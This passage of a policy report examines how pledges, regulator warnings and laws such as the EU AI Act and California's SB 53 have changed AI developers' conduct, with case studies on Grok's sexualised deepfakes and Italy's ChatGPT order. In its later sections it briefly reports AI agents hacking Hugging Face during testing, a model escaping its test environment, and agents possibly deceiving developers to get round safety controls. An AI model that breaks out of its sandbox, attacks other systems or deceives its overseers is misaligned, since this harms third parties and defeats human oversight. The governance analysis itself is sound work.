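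Still, the old pledge had some effect while it lasted. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and stricter safeguards against misuse, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the level at which its policy required them. Anthropic also paused some riskier training in August 2026, even though it had dropped the pledge by then.

### The White House accord of September 2026

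On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It creates no new legal duties, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that the models do not hack into other systems.
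2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator carries out its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The promise about hacking is an obvious response to that summer's accidents. The arrangement is also better designed than the 2023 commitments because an auditor who finds a fault now has someone to report it to, whereas nobody was assigned to check whether companies kept the 2023 commitments.

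But the public might never learn what an auditor finds, because none of the four layers requires a company to publish the findings. None sets a date for the first audit. The accord also does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, a strict auditor could lose business to a more lenient one, and two companies could both report successful audits after very different tests. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, which could reduce this problem.

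Some of the accord covers measures that companies already had in place or had promised. OpenAI's board has had an independent safety committee since 2024, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had pledged earlier in September to accept outside evaluators. The other four companies may have had more to change. An outsider could start by asking each company who its auditor is and which directors sit on its safety committee. A company that couldn't answer several months after signing would have made little progress.

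The companies wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Trump took a smaller step the same day, signing an executive order directing the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days.

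### Do pledges only record existing plans?

Sceptics argue that companies promise only what they were already going to do, and a good deal of evidence supports this. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the seven companies that first signed the White House commitments, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, and the researchers suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. Every company in the study had reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models.

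The companies' own accounts support the same conclusion. When the Brennan Center asked Google and Amazon about the White House commitments, neither identified anything it would not have done without the pledge. Google answered that it was "building on work that we started back in 2014". Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, wrote that the company had continued to invest in safety in line with its commitments, and listed testing, partnerships and labelling of AI-generated images.

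The Seoul deadline is the best evidence that voluntary commitments can change what developers do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, so the promise cannot explain those. Of the other 13 original signatories, seven had published one by March 2025: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. Several did so within days of the Paris summit. Companies working to their own schedules would be unlikely to finish similar documents in the same week, so the promise almost certainly affected when they published, and probably whether some published at all.

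Signing had less effect where companies faced little pressure at home. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, had not published one by the Paris summit either, so signing made no visible difference among Chinese companies. The French company Mistral published no framework, although the deadline was the Paris summit.

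The evidence that the Seoul promise changed how these companies test or release models is much weaker. A future agreement could make such an effect easier to detect by requiring each company to state its existing practices when it signs and to report any changes six months later. Wang and colleagues recommend the six-month report, partly to show whether companies did anything they would not have done otherwise.

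Even a pledge that only records a company's plans makes them harder to abandon quietly. Anthropic had to defend its change of policy in public, which it would not have had to do if it had never promised to pause. Legislators can also turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty. GovAI notes that the companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. A company that has already published a framework would find it hard to argue to legislators that writing one is impossible.

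## Warnings from authorities that can block, fine or prosecute

An AI company will usually take a letter from a regulator more seriously than an almost identical one from a UN official, even if both ask for better safeguards and a prompt reply. A request is made "in the shadow of the law" if the sender, or someone else who knows about it, could penalise the company for ignoring it. The phrase comes from a 1979 article about divorce, in which Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser argued that couples who bargain privately take into account what a court would give each of them.

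A regulator's warning can change a company's behaviour even when a penalty is unlikely. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom can also ask a court to have a service blocked. Suppose a company with qualifying revenue of £2 billion faces a maximum fine of £200 million. If a letter from Ofcom raises the company's estimate of the chance of that fine from 2% to 10%, the expected penalty rises from £4 million to £20 million, and a £10 million safeguard that would remove the risk becomes worth buying. The same letter from a UN official would leave the estimate at 2%, unless the company thought Ofcom might act on it. A UN official can therefore give a letter more influence by sending Ofcom a copy.

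### Sexualised images from Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk merged with X in 2025. People can use Grok privately, within X or on its own website and app, or tag its X account to get a public reply. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added a button that let people edit images on X, including pictures of strangers. Within days, users were getting Grok to edit pictures of women and some children to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children.

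The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada later made the companies say when they had introduced each restriction. The table lists those dates, taken from the regulator's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), alongside officials' actions.

| Date | Officials | xAI and X |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December | | Start investigating the images |
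| 2 January | French ministers report the images to prosecutors | |
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain | |
| 8 January | | Stop the Grok account from answering requests for sexualised deepfakes, and limit its image tools to paying users |
| 9 January | Britain's prime minister refuses to rule out a ban on X; Japan summons X's local subsidiary | X has answered Ofcom by the deadline |
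| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, block Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation | Extend the restrictions to the rest of Grok and announce them |
| 15–16 January | Canada opens an investigation; the Philippines blocks Grok | |
| 26 January | The EU opens a formal investigation | |

UN officials played no visible part in these events. On 4 February, three weeks after the main restrictions, UNICEF, the UN children's agency, called on governments to criminalise AI-generated sexual images of children. Other UN officials may have spoken earlier, but press reports on the restrictions mention only governments, regulators and the public. The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*, for example, credits "massive political intervention".

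### What came before each restriction

xAI introduced its first restrictions three days after Ofcom made contact and a day before Ofcom's deadline. No country had yet blocked Grok, and neither Ofcom nor California had opened an investigation, so those steps can't explain them. Ofcom's request can, but so can the French referral, the news coverage and the companies' wish to stop images that broke their own rules. X told the Canadian regulator that it had started work on 28 December, before Ofcom made contact. Still, the companies took eleven days to introduce technical measures, and did so while a regulator was waiting for an answer. The deadline is a plausible reason for the timing, though no public document confirms it.

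Most of the improvement in Grok's image generation came before California opened its investigation. *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (Gold, 2026) described researchers who had seen Grok refusing more requests in the days before 14 January. One group, AI Forensics, found people in minimal clothing in over half of the Grok images it sampled from the last week of December, and in close to 10% by 13 and 14 January. On 14 January, X said that nobody, including paying subscribers, could now use the Grok account to edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing, as Wagner reported in *XAI blocks Grok from making sexualized images of real people after backlash* (2026). That announcement looks like a response to California because it came only hours after the state opened its investigation.

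The announcement's wording is better evidence of the law's influence than its timing. X said it would stop people from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to Nairametrics' *Elon Musk's Grok AI blocks sexualised edits of real people* (2026). Musk wrote that Grok's principle was to obey the laws of any given country or state. A company worried mainly about its reputation would have little reason to keep offering such images where they were legal, since advertisers everywhere could read about it. But the ban on editing photographs applied worldwide, so fear of local law isn't the whole explanation. X gave a different reason for limiting the tools to paying users, saying this would help it hold abusers accountable.

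Japan's experience supports the same conclusion. Its government summoned X's subsidiary on 9 January, handed over written questions and said it might issue guidance under a national AI law that contains no penalties. A week later, a minister said X had not replied. Ofcom, which could impose a large fine, had received an answer within four days. Both requests concerned the same images, and Japan is one of X's largest markets, so market size doesn't explain the difference. But Ofcom set a firm deadline, which may explain part of it. X also had a recent reason to take European regulators seriously, because the EU had fined it €120 million in December over other matters.

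The governments that blocked Grok could offer to restore access in return for changes. The Philippines restored access on 21 January after xAI promised to remove certain tools, and Malaysia did so two days later after X added safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February.

Ofcom may even have had some influence where it had no power. Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, doesn't search several websites and can't produce pornography, as Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains. Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images on Grok's own website and app because of gaps in the Act. Ofcom says xAI still blocked images of real people in revealing clothing there, after the two had been in contact. But this is Ofcom's account of its own success, and xAI may have found it easier to use the same filter everywhere or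 wanted to discourage ministers from extending the Act.

### Whether the restrictions worked

The restrictions reduced the number of sexualised images but did not stop Grok from producing them. Reuters found that Grok kept doing so even when users said the people shown had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit images still on Grok's platform. Some of those could have been made before January, so they are weaker evidence than Reuters' tests.

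X told the Canadian regulator in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The regulator was unimpressed because X did not say how many violations there had been before. If Grok had been producing 3 million such images in eleven days, half of that would still be about 136,000 a day. xAI supplied no figures for the separate website and app.

In June the regulator found that both companies had broken Canadian privacy law. It recommended that they suspend Grok's image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked, which was the only request they refused. They agreed to an annual independent audit, regular monitoring for images that got past the safeguards, and quarterly reports with statistics. The Canadian commissioner can ask a court to enforce the law but can't impose a fine himself. He said he lacked the means to enforce his finding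 effectively, according to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*. Even so, he obtained a promise of independent checks, which is more than any developer is known to have promised in response to Türk's letter.

Ofcom has not fined X over the images. Its case was still open in October, nine months after it began, without even a provisional decision. X made several changes in the meantime. Ofcom found that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes see pornography on X, so X changed its age checks, and Ofcom dropped that part of the investigation. In May X also promised Ofcom that it would review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X met both targets in its first quarterly report, though Ofcom still doubts that it takes down enough of what it reviews. When Türk asked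 Musk in 2022 to remove hateful content promptly, he set no numerical target and had no way to demand a report.

### Joint letters from data protection authorities

National privacy regulators sometimes write to companies together. On 24 August 2023, twelve of them, including those of Britain, Canada, Australia and Mexico, published a statement on data scraping, the automated copying of personal information from websites. They sent it directly to the owners of YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, LinkedIn, Weibo and X. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2023) gives the measures they recommended, among them:

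- give a team responsibility for preventing scraping;
- limit how many profiles one account can visit in an hour or a day;
- detect and block automated visitors;
- take legal action against scrapers;
- tell the people affected and the regulators about a scrape where the law treats it as a data breach.

The regulators invited the companies to show within a month how they complied, and warned that they might publish the answers. The regulators wrote "should" throughout the letter, but noted that many of the measures were already legally required in some countries. A company that ignored the letter could therefore have been admitting that it had broken the law.

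Fourteen months later the group, now sixteen authorities, reported the outcome. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024) records that "several" of the companies had discussed the matter in writing or in online meetings. It doesn't identify them or include their replies. The UN's human rights experts are more open about this.

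The companies generally confirmed that they already used many of the recommended measures. They also described some that the regulators had not thought of, such as random web addresses for accounts, which make it harder for a program to guess the next profile's address. The regulators may therefore have learned more from the exchange than the companies did. The regulators did not record when any company introduced a measure, so there is no way to tell whether the letter prompted it.

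It also let the regulators ask how the companies used scraped data to train AI models, which their first letter had not raised. They ended by telling companies to obey privacy law when using data this way, and repeated that failure to protect data could lead to enforcement. They thanked the companies that had talked openly for sparing everyone "formal, resource-intensive enforcement action". This fairly describes how the threat of enforcement can save a regulator money, but the regulators had no measure of whether scraping had declined.

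On 23 February 2026, 61 authorities signed the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026) in response to tools that put AI-generated images on social media. They asked companies for robust safeguards, openness about what their systems can do, a quick way to have harmful images removed, and extra protection for children. The statement names no company and includes no deadline or request for a reply. No American authority signed it. It came 40 days after X announced its main restrictions, so it did not cause them.

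The 2026 statement had five times as many signatories as the 2023 letter but contained far fewer requests that anyone could check. The Canadian and Irish authorities had already opened investigations into Grok when they signed it. Either investigation posed a greater legal risk to xAI than the statement did.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a software fault had exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, and shut off ChatGPT in Italy.

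On 11 April the Garante listed what OpenAI would have to do by the end of the month to resume the service. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had made these changes:

- It published a notice explaining what personal data it used for training.
- It gave people in Europe, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a form for objecting to the use of their data in training.
- It let people ask for the deletion of false information about themselves, since it said it could not correct individual errors.
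- It asked returning Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or were over 13 and had a parent's consent.
- It asked new users for their date of birth and turned away those under 13.

The evidence that the Garante caused OpenAI's changes is unusually good. The changes closely match the Garante's list, came within 17 days of it, and included a question about age that OpenAI showed only to returning users in Italy. A company responding to general public concern would be very unlikely to limit that question to one country.

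The changes cost OpenAI little, however, compared with losing a large European market. None required it to retrain the model, and a child could get past the age question by lying. The Garante gave OpenAI until September to introduce effective age checks, a harder demand to meet. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for breaches that included inadequate age checks, and OpenAI appealed.

A company that cares less about a market can refuse to comply with its regulators. In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante then ordered it to stop processing the data.

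### American attorneys general and child safety

The attorney general of an American state is the state's chief legal officer and can sue companies under consumer protection law. On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children. They warned the companies, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it."

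Two recipients announced changes that week. Meta said on 29 August that it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or romance with teenagers. But Reuters had revealed on 14 August that Meta's internal rules allowed romantic talk with children, and a US senator opened an inquiry the next day. OpenAI announced ChatGPT's parental controls on 26 August, the day after the letter, but that was also the day a teenager's parents filed the lawsuit described earlier.

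The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a stronger hold over OpenAI. It wanted to restructure its business, and either of them could have gone to court to stop it. On 5 September they wrote to OpenAI that its safeguards had failed, referring to deaths linked to ChatGPT. In October they agreed not to oppose the new structure, on terms that went well beyond children:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
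- A safety committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

OpenAI already had the committee before the letter, but the agreement made the committee harder to weaken. The attorneys general had been examining the restructuring since 2024, so the September letter was a small part of a long negotiation. OpenAI agreed mainly because the attorneys general could block the deal.

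In December 2025, 42 attorneys general asked 13 companies to accept independent audits of their chatbots and let the auditors publish their findings without the company's approval. The companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit. No major developer seems to have publicly accepted all the requests. On 23 January, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI about Grok, nine days after X announced its main restrictions.

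On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). The states argue that Musk's companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI*, 2026). If a court agrees, developers will have a reason to test a product before release instead of adding filters after an outcry.

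### Training and internal use

These authorities mostly dealt with harms the public could see. Anyone on X could see Grok's images, and researchers could count them. Such images were already illegal, and xAI could reduce their number with a filter. If a developer trains a model that deceives its testers, or lets agents run on its own systems with weak controls, outsiders may notice nothing until there is an accident. Outside the EU, whose AI Act covers some of these risks, a regulator may also have no law to cite. Fixing the problem could mean a delay of several months. A company is least likely to act on a warning when a penalty is unlikely and complying is this burdensome.

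Regulators have sometimes influenced how companies train AI. In June 2024, Meta delayed plans to train AI on European users' public posts after Ireland's data protection authority asked it to, though it went ahead in 2025. In August 2024, X agreed to stop training Grok on certain European posts after the same authority took it to court. Both cases concerned privacy, and neither company had to show that its model was safe. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware comes closer to frontier safety, because it covers the decision to release a model, before anyone has been hurt. But the attorneys general had influence because OpenAI needed their approval to restructure, and they have no similar power over Google or Anthropic.

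An internal accident can also lead to a prosecution or a lawsuit. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, another company suffered the damage and had records of it. Laws against hacking usually require intent, so a prosecutor might struggle to convict a developer whose staff never meant the agents to attack anyone. The victim could still sue. A prosecution or lawsuit would come too late to prevent the first accident, but it might make other developers more careful.

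Regulators may be most useful for frontier safety if they can demand documents. The Canadian regulator read xAI's assessment of Grok's privacy risks and found that xAI had rated the occasional production of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. xAI had not separately assessed the Grok account on X, where most of the trouble began. An authority with the same power over frontier models could compare a developer's predictions about a new model with its test results in time to delay the release. Canada asked for its documents only after millions of images had appeared, so an authority concerned with training would need the right to ask before any public harm occurred.

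## What binding rules have changed

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a frontier developer before its models harm anyone, and to fine a developer that breaks the rules. California's law on frontier developers took effect seven months earlier. Because both laws are so new, there is far more evidence of what companies have published and reported than of whether their models have become safer.

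### Duties in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2025, companies that provide these models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

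The Act places further duties on providers of the most capable models, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. These providers must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). So when Türk asked companies to assess their effects on human rights, EU law already required some of them to do part of this.

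California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first American law on frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315, but California's duties have applied the longest.

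| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties of the largest developers | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours |
| In force from | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
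| Who enforces it | The Commission's AI Office, since 2 August 2026 | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state, normally every three months, a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The requirement is unusual because it covers unreleased models.

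The Commission could fine a developer with worldwide revenue of $40 billion up to $1.2 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. If complying with a rule meant a delay costing $100 million, the expected fine in Europe would exceed that cost once the company put the chance of the maximum fine above about 8%. In California, the fine for one violation would be too small to justify the delay even if it were certain. The company might still comply to avoid a public lawsuit, or because fines for several violations could add up.

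### What the code of practice adds

The AI Act's duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission published the code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The leading Chinese developers did not sign either. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet them.

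Under the safety chapter, a company with one of the most capable models must:

- write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office;
- assess the risks of mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
- go ahead with a model only if it judges these risks acceptable;
- send the AI Office a report on the model by the time it is released;
- have outside evaluators test the model, unless it closely resembles one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators;
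- report serious incidents within set periods, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

These requirements are much more specific than anything in Türk's letter. But a company can meet several of them by writing to the AI Office without telling the public. Mistral published no safety framework after promising one in Seoul, and its website doesn't show whether it has since given one to the Commission.

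The rule on outside evaluators also depends on who counts as one. The European Commission invited specialists to a workshop on how independent and qualified these evaluators should be, because the AI Office was still developing the requirements. Until it finishes, two companies can both report an external evaluation even if their tests were very different.

### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August.

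One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models, with questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Mondaq reports that the other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. By then, the duty to publish a summary had applied for a year, but the Commission could not fine anyone during that time. Some of these companies may not have been late, because the Act gives them until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. Even so, the number suggests that many companies did little to comply until the Commission could enforce the duty.

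The Commission sent developers its safety questions three weeks before Türk's letter, so it was already asking about outside testing when he called for independent monitoring. It could also fine developers for misleading answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the summer's accidents before making them public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies later handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which cites Euronews.

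On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission's scientific advisers had discussed that subject at a special meeting in October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

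Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had answered the earlier requests and reported incidents as the Act requires. But the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

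The Commission can increase the pressure in four steps:

1. It asks a company for documents and information.
2. If the answers are inadequate, it tests the model itself or appoints experts to do so.
3. It requires the company to reduce a risk, or restricts the model's access to the European market, a power described by Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.
4. It fines the company.

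By early December the Commission had publicly taken only the first step against the frontier developers, which was to make inquiries. Euronews called these an investigation, but Virkkunen said in November that investigations might follow. A fine would probably take many months, because the rules reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* let the company first see the file and answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

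### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during testing, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Lawyers quoted by Constantin say this puts the tests out of the Commission's reach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questioned whether the Act covers a model that breaks out of its test environment.

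The Commission can reasonably answer that the Act requires providers of the most capable models to reduce severe risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also already on the market, so OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exemption for it than for the unreleased research system.

If the lawyers are right, the Act would cover a chatbot that gives a customer dangerous instructions but might not cover a more capable system that its developer never sells. The dispute matters most for companies that use their best models internally to build the next ones. California's requirement that developers report on internal use may be more useful for overseeing such companies, even though the fine is small.

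### What companies did differently

The five levels of response set out earlier apply to laws as well as letters.

| Level | Türk's letter | Seoul commitments | EU AI Act and SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | No public reply | Not applicable | OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission |
| Promise | None that mentions the letter | 20 companies | Most leading Western developers signed the EU code |
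| Published policy | None linked to the letter | 12 companies had a full framework by December 2025 | Large developers must publish one in California |
| Changed practice | None shown | Little evidence | Developers report incidents to the Commission |
| Fewer harms | None shown | None shown | None shown |

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, citing the law as the reason. It already had a voluntary safety framework, so the law's main effect was to add a second framework that Anthropic could be penalised for ignoring. Two months later, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause from the voluntary framework.

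SB 53 would not have prevented that change. The law makes it riskier for a developer to break its own rules, but a developer can still weaken the framework the law requires if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated this part of SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. The attorney general does not seem to have brought a case.

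Before 2026 this dispute would have been about OpenAI's reputation, but a court could now decide what the disputed sentence requires. However, a company that expects such disputes has a reason to write its next framework more vaguely. It is hard to say how common they might be, because no published study seems to have scored developers against SB 53 or the EU code, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments.

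Incident reporting is the clearest change in practice, although OpenAI and Anthropic first contacted the Commission in July, shortly before it gained the power to fine them. They may have wanted to start well with a new regulator, or to make sure officials did not hear the news from journalists.

California may have received fewer reports about the same events. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI would also have to report the break-in if its agents had deceived the company to get around its safety controls in a way that made a catastrophe more likely, but lawyers could dispute whether they did. From 2027 the state must publish an annual summary of the reports it receives, without naming the companies.

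The Commission also depends less on developers' goodwill for access to models. Before August, OpenAI offered the EU access to a model with advanced cyber skills, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to KFGO. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. Virkkunen said such access would become mandatory where necessary once the new powers applied, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It isn't clear that the Commission has yet used this power against an unwilling company.

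There is little evidence that either law has delayed a frontier model. Meta withheld an image-capable model from Europe in 2024, but it complained mainly about privacy rules. OpenAI's August 2026 pause came 16 days after the Commission gained its powers, but the Hugging Face attack explains the pause much better. Even if a company withholds an unsafe model from Europe, the model can still escape during a test in California.

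### Delay, small staffs and foreign developers

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, but could not fine model developers until August 2026. The EU then postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems in areas such as law enforcement, migration and recruitment by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. According to Legal 500, it did so because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities. Law enforcement and migration are among the uses of AI that most worry the UN rights office, so the delay affects its concerns more than fears of a frontier model escaping.

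The authorities also have few people for the work. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety when Pisonero Hernández reported on the office in 2026. California's attorney general announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and several technologists. When Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* was published, California had not yet released its official system for reporting incidents under SB 53 and had only given contact details.

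A company can also submit every document on time and leave out the main danger. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X had produced three annual risk reports under the Act without assessing Grok. The EU responded by banning AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, almost a year after the Grok scandal began.

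Foreign developers are harder to regulate. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and some of the first requests went to companies in Asia. But the Commission can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Some developers also use too little computing power to reach the rules' thresholds. By published estimates, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 3 × 10^24 calculations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

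Outside groups want the Commission to go beyond asking questions. In November, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders asking for full enforcement, including fines and the removal of models from the market. According to Uuk, they also wanted the EU itself to verify companies' claims, such as those about test results and the computing power used in training. Their letter has no more legal force than Türk's, but unlike him, they asked an authority to use powers it already has.

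### American opposition to global rules

A global treaty could cover developers that European and Californian laws don't, but the United States opposes one. At the Security Council meeting that Altman and Amodei addressed in September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said his government "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He told other countries to make laws for their own people, according to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). However, Trump had signed an executive order in December 2025 discouraging American states from regulating AI.

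The administration had objected even to the UN's scientific panel, which only supplies evidence. The General Assembly approved the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against (AP, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation, a day after Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an enormous risk, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

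Other governments disagree about who should lead. On 25 November a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, after objections from the United States and the EU, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant reported that Russia had proposed the draft, with Belarus and North Korea among its co-sponsors. Many of the 57 may have been voting against Russia's leadership rather than global rules.

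European leaders became slightly more hopeful after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, saw a chance to discuss global governance with the new Congress, though she said it would take time. It may take a long time, because Trump can veto bills until January 2029 and a treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate.

### How the safety framework became a legal duty

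Abbott and Snidal judge how hard a law is by how binding and precise it is and how much authority it delegates. They argue that governments often choose softer agreements because these are easier to negotiate and let them keep more independence. A soft agreement can be a step towards a harder one, though Abbott and Snidal think it is often the better choice in its own right.

The safety framework went through several such stages in a little over two years.

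| Stage | Binding? | How precise? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | No | Capability levels and safeguards chosen by Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | No | A list of contents, with thresholds chosen by each company | Nobody |
| EU code, July 2025 | Voluntary, but a way to meet a legal duty | Named risks, reports and deadlines | The AI Office, through the Act |
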